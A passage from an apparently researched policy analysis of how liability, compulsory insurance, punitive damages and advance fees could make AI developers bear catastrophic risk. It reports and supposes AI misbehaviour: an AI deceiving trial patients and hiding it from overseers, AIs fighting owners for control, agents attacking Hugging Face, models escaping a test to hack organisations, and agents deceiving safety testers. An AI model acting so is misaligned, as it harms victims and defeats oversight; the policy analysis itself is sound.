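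The other large difference is the prize for speed. A Texas driller who spends an extra month making a well safe usually gets the same oil a month later. In the earlier example of two AI companies competing for $500 billion, the delay cost each of them $50 billion. The bonds cut water violations among small drillers by a third. Cutting a 2% chance of a $1,000 billion disaster by the same proportion would save even a fully liable company only about $6.7 billion in expected damages.

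## Extended liability and compulsory insurance for AI companies

In the earlier example, a company with $500 billion at stake spends $3.5 billion to prevent a $1,000 billion disaster, when it should spend $6.9 billion. It would have reason to spend the $6.9 billion if it also had to take the other $500 billion into account. Legislators could try to achieve this by making its shareholders, lenders, rivals or insurer responsible for what it can't pay. None of them would want this responsibility, and some could easily avoid it.

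### Shareholders and controllers

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay whatever a bankrupt company still owes the victims of its accidents, each in proportion to their shareholding (pro-rata liability). Banks and suppliers, who chose to deal with the company, would still have a claim only on the company.

Suppose a hotel fire does $200 million more damage than the hotel company can pay for. A rich investor owns 5% of the company, and two penniless hoteliers own the rest. The rule for business partners would let the victims take all $200 million from the investor, but under the pro-rata rule she would owe $10 million.

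This answers much of Easterbrook and Fischel's case for limited liability. An investor's risk would no longer depend on how rich the other shareholders were, so she wouldn't have to watch them, and she could still spread her money over many companies. Managers would have a reason to avoid risks that shareholders might have to pay for, because taking them would lower the share price. Hansmann and Kraakman also point out that people accept unlimited liability every time they drive a car.

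Under double liability, if a $500 billion AI company did $1,000 billion of harm, its shareholders would lose their shares and owe as much again as the shares had been worth, much as American bank shareholders once did. If all of them could pay, the whole $1,000 billion would be at stake, so the company would take full care and drop the $10 billion system that isn't worth building.

Shareholders would try to sell as soon as they heard about an accident. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims, or when the managers learned that claims were very likely, if that came first.

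Joseph Grundfest of Stanford replied in 1992 that the shares would move to people no court could reach. If the chance of the $1,000 billion disaster is 1%, a shareholder who would have to pay expects to lose an extra 1% of the value of her shares. A buyer in a country that ignores American judgments expects no such loss, so he can outbid her by 1%. If the chance were 10%, he could outbid her by 10%. The riskiest companies would therefore be the fastest to lose the owners whom courts can reach. Grundfest added that companies could sell fewer shares and raise money through convertible bonds, loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

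Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, answered that courts could treat such bonds as shares if a company had plainly used them to escape liability. For dangerous industries, they suggested requiring about 60% of shareholders to be American residents, institutions with large American assets, or residents of countries that had agreed to let American courts collect from their residents. Companies that bought a lot of insurance could be exempt. The shareholder requirement might be hard for AI companies to meet, because they have raised a lot of money abroad. Gulf states' investment funds own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and an American court could have trouble collecting from a foreign government.

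In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) objects that collecting pro rata from a large company's owners might take hundreds of thousands of lawsuits. LoPucki calls limited liability for accidents "one of mankind's dumbest mistakes" and lists AI among the technologies that could magnify the damage. LoPucki proposes a federal law that would impose unlimited liability only on those who control a company, an idea Nina Mendelson put forward in 2002.

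According to LoPucki, victims could usually collect from a controller in a single lawsuit. Controllers anywhere in the world would have to accept the authority of American courts, and those who didn't pay could no longer do business in the United States. HKU Law (2025) describes a milder proposal, in which controlling shareholders would be liable only for deaths and injuries, and only if they were at fault.

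Controller liability would work best against a rich parent that keeps its dangerous work in a subsidiary. If SpaceX ran its AI business as a separate company, SpaceX would have to pay that company's victims from its own assets. The rule would add much less where the controller owns little besides the AI company. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has most of its wealth in its OpenAI stake. Anthropic's seven founders hold most of the votes on most questions, but a disaster that bankrupted Anthropic would wipe out most of their fortunes too. The threat of losing the rest of their wealth might still make them more careful, as it seems to have done with New England's bankers, even if victims recovered almost nothing from them.

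*Incorporating Responsibility* proposes instead making the state that incorporates a company liable for any accident damages the company leaves unpaid. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's general budget is less than $10 billion a year, so the state couldn't pay for a $1 trillion disaster either. But it might refuse to incorporate companies that could ruin it, or require them to buy insurance first.

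### Lenders

Che and Spier (2008) show in *Strategic Judgment Proofing* that holding lenders liable can reduce care, even though lenders are easier to find than shareholders and often have more money.

Accidents involving New York's taxis rose by 41% in the 1990s. Many victims couldn't collect damages because owners split their fleets into companies with only two or three cabs each and borrowed heavily against their taxi licences, called medallions. Each medallion was worth about $275,000, but the lenders had first claim on it.

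In Che and Spier's example, an owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion and will earn $200 from the business. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. Effort that costs the owner $18 would cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%, which reduces expected harm by $100. The owner makes the effort only if it saves him more than $18.

| Rule after an accident | What the lender charges | What the owner can lose | What the effort saves him |
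|---|---|---|---|
| The lender collects before the victims | $300 | $200 | $20 |
| The victims collect before the lender | $333 | $167 | $16.70 |
| The lender must also pay the rest of the harm | $389 | $111 | $11.10 |

When the lender bears more of the risk, it charges more for the loan, which leaves the owner with less to lose. Che and Spier credit Rohan Pitchford with finding this effect of lender liability in 1995. Pitchford suggested making lenders liable for only part of the harm.

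Putting the lender first also has a drawback, because the owner could borrow another $200 against his future earnings and spend or hide it, leaving him with nothing to lose. Che and Spier therefore propose letting the lender collect first only up to a fixed limit, here the $300 that the medallion cost. Victims would be paid before any lending beyond that is repaid.

This effect is much weaker when accidents are rare. In the earlier example of a bankrupt AI company, victims shared its assets with lenders and data-centre owners and got $71 billion. If victims had been paid first, they would have got all $115 billion. With a 2% chance of disaster, lenders who risked losing $50 billion would want about $1 billion more in interest, which hardly changes what the company has at stake. Giving victims priority would therefore cost little, but it would still leave $885 billion of harm uncompensated.

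If the lenders had to pay that $885 billion, they would expect to lose nearly $18 billion, more than a third of what they had lent. Most would refuse to lend, or would lend through a shell company with no other assets. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argue that lenders who rank behind victims would watch borrowers more closely. But full care would save these lenders only $750 million on average, so they wouldn't press hard for precautions that cost $6.9 billion.

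### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two financial responsibility requirements. One requires a company to own a minimum amount of assets, and the other lets it make up any shortfall with insurance.

A minimum asset requirement keeps out those with the least to lose, who would take the least care and are the most likely to go ahead when they shouldn't. In Shavell's model, it doesn't make anyone else more careful. It also keeps out some people whose activity is worth the risk, so the best minimum is lower than the possible harm. Excluding someone who can pay for almost all the harm achieves almost nothing, because they already make nearly the right decisions.

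A law requiring AI developers to be worth at least $500 billion would exclude nearly every start-up. A developer worth exactly $500 billion would still spend only half of what it should on care.

Insurance can do more to encourage precaution if the insurer can see what the company does. Shavell imagines a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000, and cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him an expected $100. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000, and the same precaution cuts his premium by $500.

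If an insurer can't see what precautions an AI company takes, it can't base the premium on them. The company then has less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for an accident. The premium also uses up money that the company would otherwise have had at stake. In that case, compulsory insurance can be worse than requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets.

Suppose the law made the company with $500 billion at stake buy $1,000 billion of cover, and an insurer could somehow provide it. If the insurer could observe the company's precautions, its premium would fall from $20 billion with no care to $5 billion with full care, so the company would take full care. If it couldn't, it would expect no care and charge $20 billion regardless. The company would then spend nothing on care, and the chance of disaster would be 2%, twice what it was without insurance.

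Even a flat premium can keep dangerous projects from starting, though. No company would pay $20 billion to build a system that earns $10 billion. The same premium would also deter a company from building a system that earns $15 billion, although that system would be worth building with proper care.

Shavell also notes that most such laws let people use their own assets to meet the requirement. Under such a law, the richest AI companies might never have to buy insurance.

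### How nuclear operators pay for each other's accidents

In the 1950s most American utilities wouldn't build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers wouldn't sell them enough. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to solve this. The Act requires operators to have cover, which pays claims even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. In return, it caps what the industry can owe. After a serious accident, operators also give up some of their usual defences, such as arguing that they took proper care.

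The Congressional Research Service (2025) sets out the current amounts, which come to about $16.3 billion if the surcharge applies:

| Who would pay | Most they would pay |
|---|---|
| The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Owners of all 95 reactors, $158.0 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| The same owners, through a possible 5% surcharge | $0.75 billion |

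The $500 million insurance requirement for a reactor depends on what insurers will sell, not on how much harm the reactor could do. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in January 2024 the requirement rose from $450 million because American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the policies, had decided to offer more.

Reactor owners pay the rest only if an accident happens, and no more than about $25 million a year for each reactor, so full payment would take more than six years. A company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.2 billion for another company's mistake, which gives it a good reason to care how other companies run their plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. They may have done this mainly because they feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them.

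The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* says the liability cap helped encourage private investment in nuclear power. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the public bears the risk of any harm above it. An accident that did $100 billion of harm would leave about $84 billion unpaid unless Congress stepped in.

Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year per reactor, while in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. The estimates depend mostly on the odds of a very large accident, which nobody knows well.

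Removing the cap on liability would not by itself ensure that a company could pay for the harm it caused. Japan does not limit a nuclear operator's liability, but after the Fukushima accident in 2011, the operator needed government support to compensate victims and stay in business.

### Friedman's plan to make rivals pay

Friedman proposes a similar arrangement for the leading AI companies, but without a fixed cap. If one of them did more harm than it could pay for, the others would pay the rest. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, through which American insurance companies pay policyholders' claims when another insurer fails.

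Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. The others would normally pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. Friedman would allow exceptions, for example if a failing company were close to a major safety breakthrough or its technology might end up with less scrupulous owners. The rescued company might then have to pay its rivals back.

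Making rivals liable for damages a company can't pay gives them a reason to want it to take more care. The company's own incentive doesn't change, because it still loses only what it owns. Suppose the rivals would owe the $500 billion that the company couldn't pay. If the company spent $6.9 billion on care instead of $3.5 billion, the chance of disaster would fall from 1% to 0.5%, saving the rivals $2.5 billion on average and the company another $2.5 billion. Together, these savings exceed the extra $3.4 billion, so the rivals could pay part of it and everyone would gain.

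The plan could also give companies a reason to support regulation. In the earlier race between two companies with $250 billion at stake, a rule forcing both to take full care would cost each about $3 billion, so both had reason to lobby against it. If each also owed up to $250 billion for the other's disasters, the same rule would leave each about $0.6 billion better off. Neither would be careful on its own, because falling behind would still cost it $50 billion.

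Friedman expects companies to respond by setting up joint insurance funds and sharing tools that keep AI systems under control. At present, a company that develops such a tool bears the whole cost, while its rivals can copy it. He suggests exempting these agreements from competition law.

Computing power and revenue measure how much AI a company builds, not how safely it builds it, so a careful company with large data centres might owe more than a reckless one with small ones. Inspectors would have to judge safety directly, and would run into the same problem as Shavell's insurers.

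Another problem is that the rivals may be in trouble at the same time. Guaranty associations work because one insurer's failure usually leaves the others healthy. An AI disaster large enough to bankrupt one developer would probably frighten customers away from the rest, and governments might suspend all their models. If that halved the value of the other companies, half the money behind Friedman's promise could disappear just when victims needed it.

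### Trout's plan for a specialised insurer

Trout would require the leading AI developers to buy catastrophe insurance. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which provides insurance for AI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) that he did his research before joining the company and without its funding.

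Trout argues against a broad insurance requirement with low limits, such as $100 million of cover for every business that builds or uses AI. Insurers would probably compete for these customers, exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it, and learn what to charge only as claims came in. The richest developers would meet the requirement through captives, which are insurers that cover only their parent company. Since the same owners pay either way, a captive has little reason to challenge its parent.

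Trout would instead require only a few frontier developers to buy insurance, but for at least $2 billion each. Their policies would have to cover attacks on infrastructure, biological and nuclear harm, and the widespread failure of AI agents, some of which insurers normally exclude. Captive insurers wouldn't count, and only insurers with strong credit ratings could provide the coverage. The nuclear law is more lenient, since it lets operators count self-insurance toward their first $500 million of coverage, according to the statute's text on OpenJurist.

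After talking to insurers, Trout expects them to balk at covering much more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government could force ordinary insurers to provide the cover together, at higher prices. Either way there would probably be only one insurer. Trout considers this an advantage, because in a competitive market customers may take the benefits of an insurer's safety research to a cheaper rival. The mutual could also borrow engineers from the AI companies, which have most of the expertise.

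The $2 billion of cover wouldn't make much difference to a company's incentives. A company that could cause $1,000 billion of harm and had $100 billion at stake would still have far too little to lose. Trout is counting on the insurer to inspect developers and refuse cover to careless ones. Developers couldn't operate without cover, so the insurer would have much more influence than its $2 billion suggests.

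But the insurer might not use that influence to prevent the largest disasters. Cutting the chance of disaster from 2% to 0.5% would save the insurer only $30 million on average, whether the disaster did $2 billion of harm or $2,000 billion. A mutual's owners would be the developers that had to pay for the extra care, so they would be unlikely to vote to spend $6.9 billion to save $30 million. They might still act to protect the industry's reputation, as the nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. Nuclear plants also have a regulator that can shut them down, so it is hard to know how much of their good record is due to insurers.

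### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Insurers would have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, but Trout argues that they have managed without much data before. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums for American reactors that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's best-known estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years, and a later study found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

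This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the nuclear insurers had little competition and barely understood the risk they were covering. They might have charged high prices even if reactors had been much safer. Their prices turned out to fit the facts, but this may have been due more to caution than to an understanding of the risk.

Trout also describes cases where insurers did badly. Before September 2001, many American policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and afterwards Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout concludes that insurers can often price dangers they have thought of, even very uncertain ones, but not dangers they haven't thought of. He would therefore require the AI insurer to look for new threats regularly.

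People foresee AI catastrophes but disagree widely about the odds. For a $2 billion policy, a fair premium is $2 million a year if the annual risk is 0.1%, and $200 million if it is 10%. Trout says that insurers would charge roughly 6% to 10% of the limit even on much smaller policies. At 10%, a leading developer would pay $200 million a year, which is small compared with a $500 billion prize for winning the race. Disasters too large for any insurer to cover would still need another remedy, probably from the government.

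Inspectors can safely attack a copy of an AI model to see how it behaves, which is an advantage over nuclear power. They could repeat the tests every few months as models change. But the tests are less useful if the model can detect them, and an insurer that trusted them too much would charge its most dangerous customers too little.

### Newcomers and foreign rivals

A $200 million premium that OpenAI could easily afford could ruin a start-up. Trout suggests scaling the required cover with the size of a developer's business, which would help newcomers but give less protection against a small, reckless company. Excluding some newcomers might have a benefit, since fewer competitors could make the race safer. But a mutual owned by the leading developers could use its safety conditions to keep rivals out. Trout notes that American insurance law would forbid the mutual from excluding an AI company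 arbitrarily, but a condition that only the largest companies could afford might not look arbitrary.

Foreign companies that sell to Americans are fairly easy to cover, because a government can bar them from doing business until they buy insurance or accept liability. This doesn't work against a Chinese developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, since it may not need American customers, or against a company that trains a dangerous system abroad and never sells it. If the rules slowed American developers by three months, a foreign rival could use the time to catch up. In the race models, that would make American companies less willing to accept the rules, even if the rules were good for everyone else.

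### Who ends up paying for the insurance

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, points out that most injured people already have their own insurance. If AI companies must also insure against the same injuries, they will add the cost to their prices.

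Suppose AI accidents cost the average user $100 a year in medical bills, which her health insurance pays. Strict liability might add $150 a year to what she pays for AI products, because the makers' insurers must cover the medical bills and legal costs. If her health premium hardly fell, and strict liability prevented a fifth of the accidents, she would pay about $150 more a year for a $20 reduction in accident costs.

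Geistfeld's objection is a strong argument against requiring every AI business to insure against every injury, but a much weaker one against a requirement like Trout's, which covers only disasters. Most victims of an engineered virus or a failed power grid wouldn't be customers of the company responsible, and their own insurance might not cover the loss. Compulsory insurance would also improve safety far more for disasters than for everyday accidents.

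### Insurance without liability

A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If the law held nobody responsible for an agent that acted on its own, as Weil fears, the victims would get nothing from the developer's insurer, however large the policy. Friedman's plan has the same gap, as he acknowledges, because rivals wouldn't have to pay for a company that no court had found liable.

When the law is uncertain, an insurer can also save money by fighting claims instead of preventing accidents. Suppose victims would win 30% of the time. If the insurer's lawyers cut that to 15%, its expected payments would fall by half, just as they would if the chance of disaster fell by half. Hiring lawyers probably costs much less than making a self-improving AI system twice as safe. Trout notes that some cyber insurers have behaved this way and regards it as the most serious way insurance can fail.

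Having only one insurer could make this worse under a negligence rule, because courts often judge a company's care by what is normal in its industry. An insurer that covered every leading developer could reduce its payouts by keeping that standard low, and it might not want to fund research that would raise it.

Trout would avoid both problems by making developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were at fault. In the 1910s, American states made employers liable for workplace injuries on the same basis. Insurers then sent inspectors and engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery and other changes probably explain some of the fall.

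## Charging in advance for disasters no one could pay for afterwards

Trout's compulsory policies would cover each developer for about $2 billion of harm. No insurer or company could come close to paying for a disaster that cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. Several writers therefore want to charge AI companies in advance for the risk of such a disaster.

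### Extra damages for near misses

Under Weil's proposal, a court hearing an ordinary lawsuit over a near miss would make the company compensate the victims and also pay for the catastrophe it risked. The second payment would be punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victims' loss.

Weil imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the patients, that would give each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

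The $2 billion is the right charge only if a near miss was certain. If half of such systems never had one, their developers would pay nothing, so the others would have to pay double. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster, for example, has an expected disaster cost of $10 billion.

| Chance of a near miss | Extra damages needed for each one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $20 billion |
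| 1 in 10 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $1 trillion |

OpenAI or Anthropic could probably pay $20 billion, but $1 trillion would bankrupt either. A company with $500 billion at stake can pay the full charge only if the chance of a near miss is at least 2%.

Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ)

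The punitive damages for one victim are *S* = *N* × *C*ₚ/*C*ₜ, where *N* is the expected harm that nobody could pay for, *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is all the payable harm the developer should have expected. If a near miss would do $10 million of harm and has a 1 in 2 chance of happening, *C*ₜ is $5 million, so the victims together receive twice *N* if it happens. Weil suggests that courts could estimate *C*ₜ from the harm the system actually did. That would be easier, but *C*ₜ would then be $10 million, and the developer would pay *N* only half the time, which on average is half of what it should pay.

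The last fraction gives more to victims when preventing their injuries would also do more to reduce the catastrophic risk. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve a victim's expected harm also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average *E*ₚ across all the payable harm. Suppose half of a system's payable harm comes from deceiving patients, with an *E*ₚ of 1, and half from overbilling other patients by mistake, with an *E*ₚ of 0.2. The deceived patients would receive $8.3 billion of a $10 billion charge, and the overbilled patients $1.7 billion.

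The formula partly deals with the worry that companies would train away small failures without reducing the large danger. If a company halved the chance of a near miss but not the catastrophic risk, the charge for each near miss would double, so its expected punitive damages would stay the same. But once the charge is more than the company can pay, making near misses rarer does save it money. A company that could pay at most $500 billion would cut its expected payment from $5 billion to $500 million by reducing the chance of a near miss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The expected cost to everyone else would still be $10 billion.

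### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson wanted a rule that didn't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk. His proposal, in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*, concerns "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself very quickly, comes to want something quite different from what its owners want, and escapes their control. He expects many near misses for every such disaster, including AIs that try to hide their plans and fail. The AI's owner would be strictly liable for the harm and would pay

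*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed sum and *F* is a multiplier greater than 1. *N* means something different from Weil's *N*. It is the number of these eight conditions that helped cause the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
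- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

Hanson leaves *M* and *F* open. If *M* and *H* are $100 million each and *F* is 3, the owner would pay:

| Conditions met | Damages |
|---|---|
| 2 | $1.8 billion |
| 4 | $16.2 billion |
| 6 | $145.8 billion |
| 8 | $1,312 billion |

If an accident meets six conditions, the damages exceed OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, and most developers would again be judgment-proof. Hanson would require owners to carry insurance, but that would probably add no more than Trout's $20 billion to what they could pay. So the formula works best for moderately alarming accidents and worst for those that come closest to disaster.

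Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it, said he could see the rule helping if countries enforced it worldwide. Weil was less convinced, objecting in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that the formula gives every condition equal weight and that many of them are matters of degree. For example, an AI that writes improvements to its own training code for engineers to approve is partly improving itself, but a jury would have to answer yes or no, and a yes would triple the amount owed.

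Today's leading models also meet some of the conditions from the start, since they can do a wide range of tasks and often work as agents. If those two conditions contributed to an accident that did $1 million of harm, the owner would owe $909 million. A smaller *M* would fix this, but the owner would then owe less for a minor incident that came close to disaster.

### A government fee for each training run

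Weil and Hanson would both wait for an accident before charging developers. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes charging them each time they train a model above a certain size, in return for a government promise to cover disasters too large for insurers. Trout notes that governments would also be judgment-proof after extinction, so for that risk the fee is really a tax.

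A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do. To estimate the odds, it would regularly survey experts, including the developers, who know the most about their systems but have good reason to play down the danger. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out more common than people predicted.

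Suppose the survey asks whether a training run has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. On average, people predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes score ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and those who said no score ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than others do. Someone who privately thinks the risk is high therefore expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, so she expects to earn the most by saying yes, as long as she thinks most other people are answering honestly.

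A developer might still lie to lower its fee, so Trout would ignore the developer's own answers when setting that fee. Playing down the danger would then only help its rivals. He would also fine companies that colluded and reward people who reported them.

Some of the money would go to safety research. The government would add more to projects that many developers supported, under a formula called quadratic financing. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would raise the total to $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing.

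Trout's companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), argues that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the risk. Such developers would worry too little about having to pay damages, but a fee costs them the same however small they think the risk is.

Trout criticises the fees the American government once charged nuclear plants for similar cover. The fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so they gave its operators no reason to run it more safely. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for improvements in software. That fee would have the same flaw unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions.

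*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a milder version, in which private insurers and the industry would pay first and the government would cover the rest, perhaps in return for premiums and security requirements. Weil rejects this model for AI because developers would have no reason to worry about harm above their share. He thinks it is more defensible for nuclear power, since regulators know how to make reactors safe.

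### Paying people before risking their lives

An insurer could sell a policy against human extinction very cheaply, because it would never have to pay a claim. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, therefore proposes "apocalypse insurance," under which a company would have to pay each person before putting their life at risk.

At $10 million a life, a company would have to pay $8 trillion to take a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. A 1 in 10 million chance would cost $8 billion, which it might be able to afford. But Soares would also charge for the loss of humanity's whole future, which would raise the price enormously.

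He would let companies borrow against their future success, which creates a loophole. A company that expected to control most of the world's wealth after building superintelligence could offer everyone a slightly larger share of it. If people accepted, the company would run the same risk without having spent anything. Some people would also refuse at any price, so somebody would have to decide whether their refusal could stop the project.

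Soares doesn't think any existing institution could run the scheme. He wants governments to enforce a worldwide halt instead, and uses the insurance idea to argue that even someone who dislikes government should object to companies taking this risk without paying for it.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors already cover some losses from hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity, which would sell bonds and keep the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors interest every year. If a specified kind of disaster happened, the money would go towards the damages and the investors would lose it.

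The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that for taking an unfamiliar risk, so they would charge 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could buy a total of $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market might later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

An index of safety practices would set each developer's rate, but the reward for being safe would be small. Paying 10% instead of 14% saves $4 million a year on $100 million of bonds. On $1 billion it saves $40 million, far less than the $50 billion that a delay cost each company in the earlier example of a race. The rate also wouldn't reflect the risk of extinction, since investors don't need compensation for losing a bond in a disaster that would kill them too.

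The bonds could still produce useful information. If nobody bought them at a plausible price, the proposal's backers would take it as a sign that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. But investors might also avoid the bonds because an AI disaster would lower the value of their technology shares at the same time.

The contract would also have to define a disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. It would be faster to pay out as soon as an AI gained unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, but little harm might have been done by then.

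### When near misses are rare or hidden

If an AI system behaves well until it causes a catastrophe, neither Weil's scheme nor Hanson's collects anything. Weil concedes this, but he told AXRP that near misses don't have to happen often, or at all, as long as developers expect them. A company that feared a $20 billion charge might be careful enough never to pay one. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grew, so even a company that dismissed the danger would have to convince an insurer.

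In Tan's model, a warning shot doesn't slow the race, because each side expects to suffer from the next disaster no matter who causes it. Weil's charge would fall only on the company responsible, so it could still deter that company.

Some kinds of near miss may be common. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of AI agents misbehaving. If a developer expected 10,000 incidents from a system with $10 billion in expected disaster harm, it would have to pay an extra $1 million per incident if the charge were spread evenly. But most incidents probably have little to do with catastrophe, so Weil's formula would put most of the charge on a few.

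Companies may be able to hide those few. After OpenAI disclosed its attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, none of which had noticed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). If each break-in had carried a $20 billion charge, the review would have cost Anthropic $60 billion, so a company in that position might prefer not to do one.

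Economists usually suggest raising damages to make up for undetected cases. If victims discover only one near miss in three, courts would triple the damages. That gives companies a stronger reason to be careful, but also to hide what happens. A large discount for prompt reporting would help. Trout's fee avoids most of this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone finding an accident, though companies would still have reason to hide bad news from the experts in the survey.

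### What American courts would allow

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. The Supreme Court has also held that very large awards can violate due process, and in 2003 it said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. In Weil's drug trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. A limit of nine times would reduce them from $2 billion to $90 million.

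In 2007 the Court ruled that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly everyone harmed in an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit. A 1993 ruling is more helpful to Weil. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages over a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage.

Courts would also need to change how they value death. In almost every state, they don't count what a life was worth to the person who lost it. Applied literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, because there would be no medical bills and no grieving relatives. Weil doubts that a court would go that far, but he still wants legislatures to change the rule.

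He thinks courts are unlikely to make the main changes and that legislation is more promising. A statute would also warn companies in advance, which might answer part of the due process objection. He admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, but if they were already considering a ban on training larger models, liability might look like the moderate choice.

Trout thinks punitive damages would be a poor signal even if the law allowed them, because companies might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. A fee set by Congress would give them less to litigate and wouldn't have to meet the limits on punitive damages.

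### The agent attacks of 2026

Neither Weil's scheme nor Hanson's was law when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the case shows how each might work. Rather than sue, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and a full record of what the agents had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. Novak (2026) writes in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* that Delangue seemed to be hinting that his company was too small to take on OpenAI in court.

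Weil's charge can only be added to an award of damages. The chance of winning billions might have changed Delangue's mind, but only if the victim could keep much of the money. Weil has suggested that some of the punitive damages might go to others, and Hanson would give most of the extra money to a much broader group. That would be fairer, but it would give victims less reason to sue.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September, asking for a court order to prevent further attacks. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reports a suit in November. The September complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If a victim seeking damages could prove that, it would probably count as recklessness.

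The jury would still have to decide how close the attack came to catastrophe. OpenAI could cite security researchers who blame a badly configured test environment, while the victim could point to hundreds of agents working together without permission. If the jury thought there had been a 1 in 10 million chance of a $100 trillion disaster, the expected cost would be $10 million. At 1 in 10,000, it would be $10 billion.

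Under Hanson's formula, the jury would answer narrower questions. Suppose the attack did $10 million of harm, with *M* and *F* as before. OpenAI's agents could do many kinds of task and acted on their own, and one obtained a key to Hugging Face's systems, which a jury might treat as theft. If the jury found that all three conditions were met, OpenAI would owe about $3 billion. If the jury also found that OpenAI had monitored the agents negligently, the company would owe $8.9 billion, and if the jury found intentional deception too, $26.7 billion.

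Deception may well come up in later cases, since a British evaluation in August found signs of it in agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

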